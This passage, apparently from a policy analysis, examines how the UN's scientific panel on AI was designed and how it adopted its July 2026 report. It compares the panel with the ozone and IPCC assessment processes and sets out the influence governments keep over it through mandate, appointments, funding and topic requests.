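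The paper also advised against a third option, a purely technical, scientist-led process at the UN, because such a process could dilute the material on AI's risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. The UN then set up a process close to the one the paper had advised against.

### The ozone treaty votes on measures instead

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It requires its parties to review those controls at least every four years, using assessments by panels of experts. The parties can tell the experts which questions to address. Scientists write the chapters and executive summary of the main scientific assessment, and settle the wording after other scientists review it. Governments do not approve the summary line by line.

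Governments bargain at the next stage, when the protocol allows them to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, based on the assessments. They must first seek consensus, but if that fails they can decide by a two-thirds vote, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries that get extra time to comply and the other parties. A government that dislikes a finding can therefore oppose the measure that would follow from it, and has less reason to fight over the summary.

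This arrangement would be hard to copy for AI. The ozone assessments deal with a limited set of chemicals and inform decisions made by the parties to a treaty. Governments have no comparable treaty on AI, so the wording of a report may be one of the few things they can argue about together. The ozone assessments still show that governments can use a summary they never approved if they asked for the evidence and need it for a decision.

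### How governments designed the UN panel

The first draft of the resolution creating the UN's AI panel, in March 2025, proposed two bodies. Morse and colleagues describe them as an advisory committee of 40 people, elected by the General Assembly but serving in a personal capacity, and an expert committee of 20 appointed by the Secretary-General. By June, a later draft (United Nations, 2025) proposed a single panel of 40 members, still serving in a personal capacity. Neither draft included the council of states that Morse and colleagues wanted.

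The General Assembly adopted the final text, resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The panel must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. It must present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and others that the same resolution created. The panel can also issue shorter thematic briefs, and it updates the Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution calls the annual report a "summary report", but this means the whole assessment. The resolution does not provide for a separate summary for governments to approve.

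Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, explains in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations how governments came to have so little control. Developing countries wanted a limited role for governments in guiding the panel's administration and governance, and more involvement in nominating experts. The global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Oweke calls what the developing countries wanted a "tenuous link", though a negotiator from the other side might have called it a first step towards political control.

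This account has some support from the other side. At a General Assembly meeting on 19 June 2026, France's delegate said that France had sought to ensure the panel's independence when governments drew up its mandate. The source is UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), a machine-made record that may contain errors. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, also said that independence had been contentious, but she had just cited Oweke, so her remark is not separate confirmation.

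According to Oweke, governments agreed much more easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Yet four of its forty members work mainly for large American technology firms. Governments also wanted to limit the UN's own influence, and were unwilling to give the secretariat to its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from other UN agencies.

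All the IPCC's member governments meet in a plenary to decide its rules of procedure, but the UN panel has no plenary. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, which left the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to work out the rules. Developing countries did not get the formal role for governments they wanted, but the global North did not get written rules to protect the panel's independence either.

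### Who adopted the July 2026 report

The forty experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adopted the preliminary report themselves. In the report's opening pages, the panel states that it "exercised full discretion" over what to include. According to the UN's FAQ, the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". That phrase might rule out only review or approval by UN officials, but the panel has no body of member states that could approve a text.

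Bengio described the procedure at the June meeting. Seven working groups drafted the text, and every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. Each group had a volunteer facilitator who kept it on schedule but had no more say than other members. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions between the whole panel's weekly meetings.

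At a retreat in Madrid in April, panel members asked what would happen if one of them disagreed with a conclusion strongly enough to hold up the report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and give it a go or a no-go. Anyone who disagreed could have their disagreement stated at the end of the report, but nobody used this option. Bengio told the Assembly that "no one can actually veto what the majority of the panel members think".

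This is author control by a group. Bengio has the final say on the International AI Safety Report, but on the UN panel he shares the decision with thirty-nine others. If each expert had a veto and a 2% chance of using it on any sentence, fewer than half the sentences would survive, as in the bottom row of the table above. The Madrid rule avoids this by letting a majority overrule a minority, but Bengio did not specify how large the majority must be.

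The members sought broad agreement anyway. Ressa told governments that when forty scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and that they should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The panel avoided a government veto, but seeking consensus still moderated its report somewhat. But its members had less reason than diplomats to protect a national position, and Ressa said they had found it remarkably easy to agree across national lines.

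The forty members may have disagreed on some points even though no dissents were recorded. The panel's disclaimer does not require members to endorse every point, so a member with one or two objections had little need for a formal note. This probably made it easier to finish the report on time, but readers cannot tell which findings were disputed. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, and that the report smooths over the disagreements.

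### Whether governments saw a draft

Governments as a group do not seem to have seen a draft, judging by what delegates asked at the meeting on 19 June, twelve days before publication. South Korea's delegate asked the panel to share the report before the Global Dialogue, and said that the co-chairs had so far shared only "the skeletons". The European Union asked for the main conclusions, and the United Arab Emirates asked whether the report covered people with disabilities.

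Ressa told them that the panel set strict limits on who could see its documents and attend its meetings. The text was still not completely closed to outsiders. Nine rapporteurs from UN agencies supported the secretariat, and three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. To protect the panel's independence, those three answered to the panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters. Individual members could also have shown a draft to officials at home, although the confidentiality rules were presumably meant to prevent this.

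Any comments made in June probably came too late to change the report. Bengio spoke of the members' sign-off in the past tense, which suggests they had already settled the text. India asked the panel to give AI's benefits as much attention as its risks. Several other governments asked for recommendations, which Bengio refused to give because they would quickly politicise the panel.

Some of what governments wanted may have reached the text through the panel's members. Ressa said the panel had debated the balance between risks and opportunities, and that members from developing countries had argued strongly for the opportunities. The executive summary begins by promising a balanced analysis and describes AI's potential benefits before its risks. This opening suits what India's delegate wanted, but the panel seems to have arrived at it without a government editing the draft.

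Governments received the report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page has the executive summary in the UN's six official languages, but the full report only in English and French. The summary may be the only part that officials who work in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish can easily read.

### Rules the panel has not published

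The panel's members have the legal status of UN experts on mission, so they have promised not to take instructions from any government. They must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and Ressa said they must keep these disclosures up to date. The procedure for signing off on a report is known mainly from Bengio's description to the Assembly.

Tucker and colleagues found no explanation, in the report or in documents on the panel's organisation, of how the panel decides what to include when members disagree or how it chose its topics. The panel did not publish members' declarations of interest. At the June meeting, the UK had asked whether the panel would publish its methodology and how it divided the drafting between members and others. Tucker and colleagues are not hostile to the idea of a UN panel, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended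 creating it.

They also thought it unclear whether governments filter the panel's reports. The UN's FAQ and Bengio's account largely rule out formal approval, since neither allows for it. Informal influence is harder to rule out without a public record of who commented on what. The IPCC gives governments much more power than the UN panel does, but it publishes its review comments, so outsiders can trace a government's requests. The UN panel publishes less evidence that outsiders could use to check whether governments influenced its reports.

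Funding raises the same problem. The preliminary report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, but gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of improper influence. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had also financed AI companies it assesses. Keeping governments out of the text does not solve that problem, and may have made it worse if it forced the panel to look for private money.

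### What is settled for May 2027

The panel had just under four months from its first meeting to publication, and it chose to make the July report a preliminary assessment. In its press release, the United Nations (2026) promised the first comprehensive report for 2027. That report is supposed to inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

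By November 2026 the panel had started to publish its thematic briefs. The planned topics included AI and the environment, child safety, and how well existing AI governance works. The panel also intends to consult more outside experts, and Bengio has mentioned a possible mechanism for this. The panel's published plans do not include a government review of the 2027 draft. Even a quick approval process of seven weeks would require a finished draft by mid-March.

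In October the President of the General Assembly chose the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis to chair the second Dialogue. South Korea had asked to see the first report early, and may well ask again. The two ambassadors must also hold talks among governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance. The results will go to the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel.

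Governments will therefore negotiate about AI in parallel with the panel's work, and can do so without changing its findings. This resembles the ozone arrangement, except that the AI talks are meant to produce common priorities instead of binding limits. A government can ignore the panel's report in such talks more easily than it could ignore an ozone assessment when voting on a chemical.

### The hold that governments keep

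Governments cannot edit the panel's text, but they decide what it may write about. Resolution 79/325 restricts it to non-military uses of AI. The preliminary report therefore leaves out autonomous weapons, and treats malicious uses of chemical and biological technology as outside its mandate where they concern the military. This is a serious gap in an assessment of AI's risks, and governments created it before the experts began writing. The panel does at least tell readers about the restriction.

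Appointments give governments broader but slower influence. The Secretary-General put forward forty of more than 2,600 applicants, after considering government nominations among other things, and the General Assembly appointed them to the panel in February 2026. Their terms run until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. A government that dislikes the 2027 report can push for different experts when their terms end, but the current members should have published another report by then. Members who hope to be reappointed might still write with that in mind.

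Funding could affect the panel sooner. Bengio told the Assembly that further retreats would be vital and asked governments to keep paying for them. If a large donor withdrew, the panel might have to meet less or publish fewer briefs within months. The three governments thanked in its report are all wealthy, so the side that opposed a formal role for governments holds this informal influence. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled or protected funding, so that no single government's money is tied to a particular report. This would reduce donors' influence without giving other governments any control over the text.

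Governments can also ask the panel to study particular topics. In June the European Union suggested nine topics for briefs, and the panel has said that it "stands ready to take on new tasks" from member states. Such requests can leave less time for other subjects, especially since the members have other jobs. But requesting a brief on cybersecurity does not determine its conclusions, and the panel can decide which briefs are necessary.

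Governments' strongest power is to change the panel itself. The General Assembly created it by resolution in 2025 and can change it by another. Unlike the IPCC, the Assembly can decide by vote. A few unhappy governments could not force a change, but a large majority could add a council of states or a government review. The review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027 would be an obvious occasion, four months after the panel presents its first full report.
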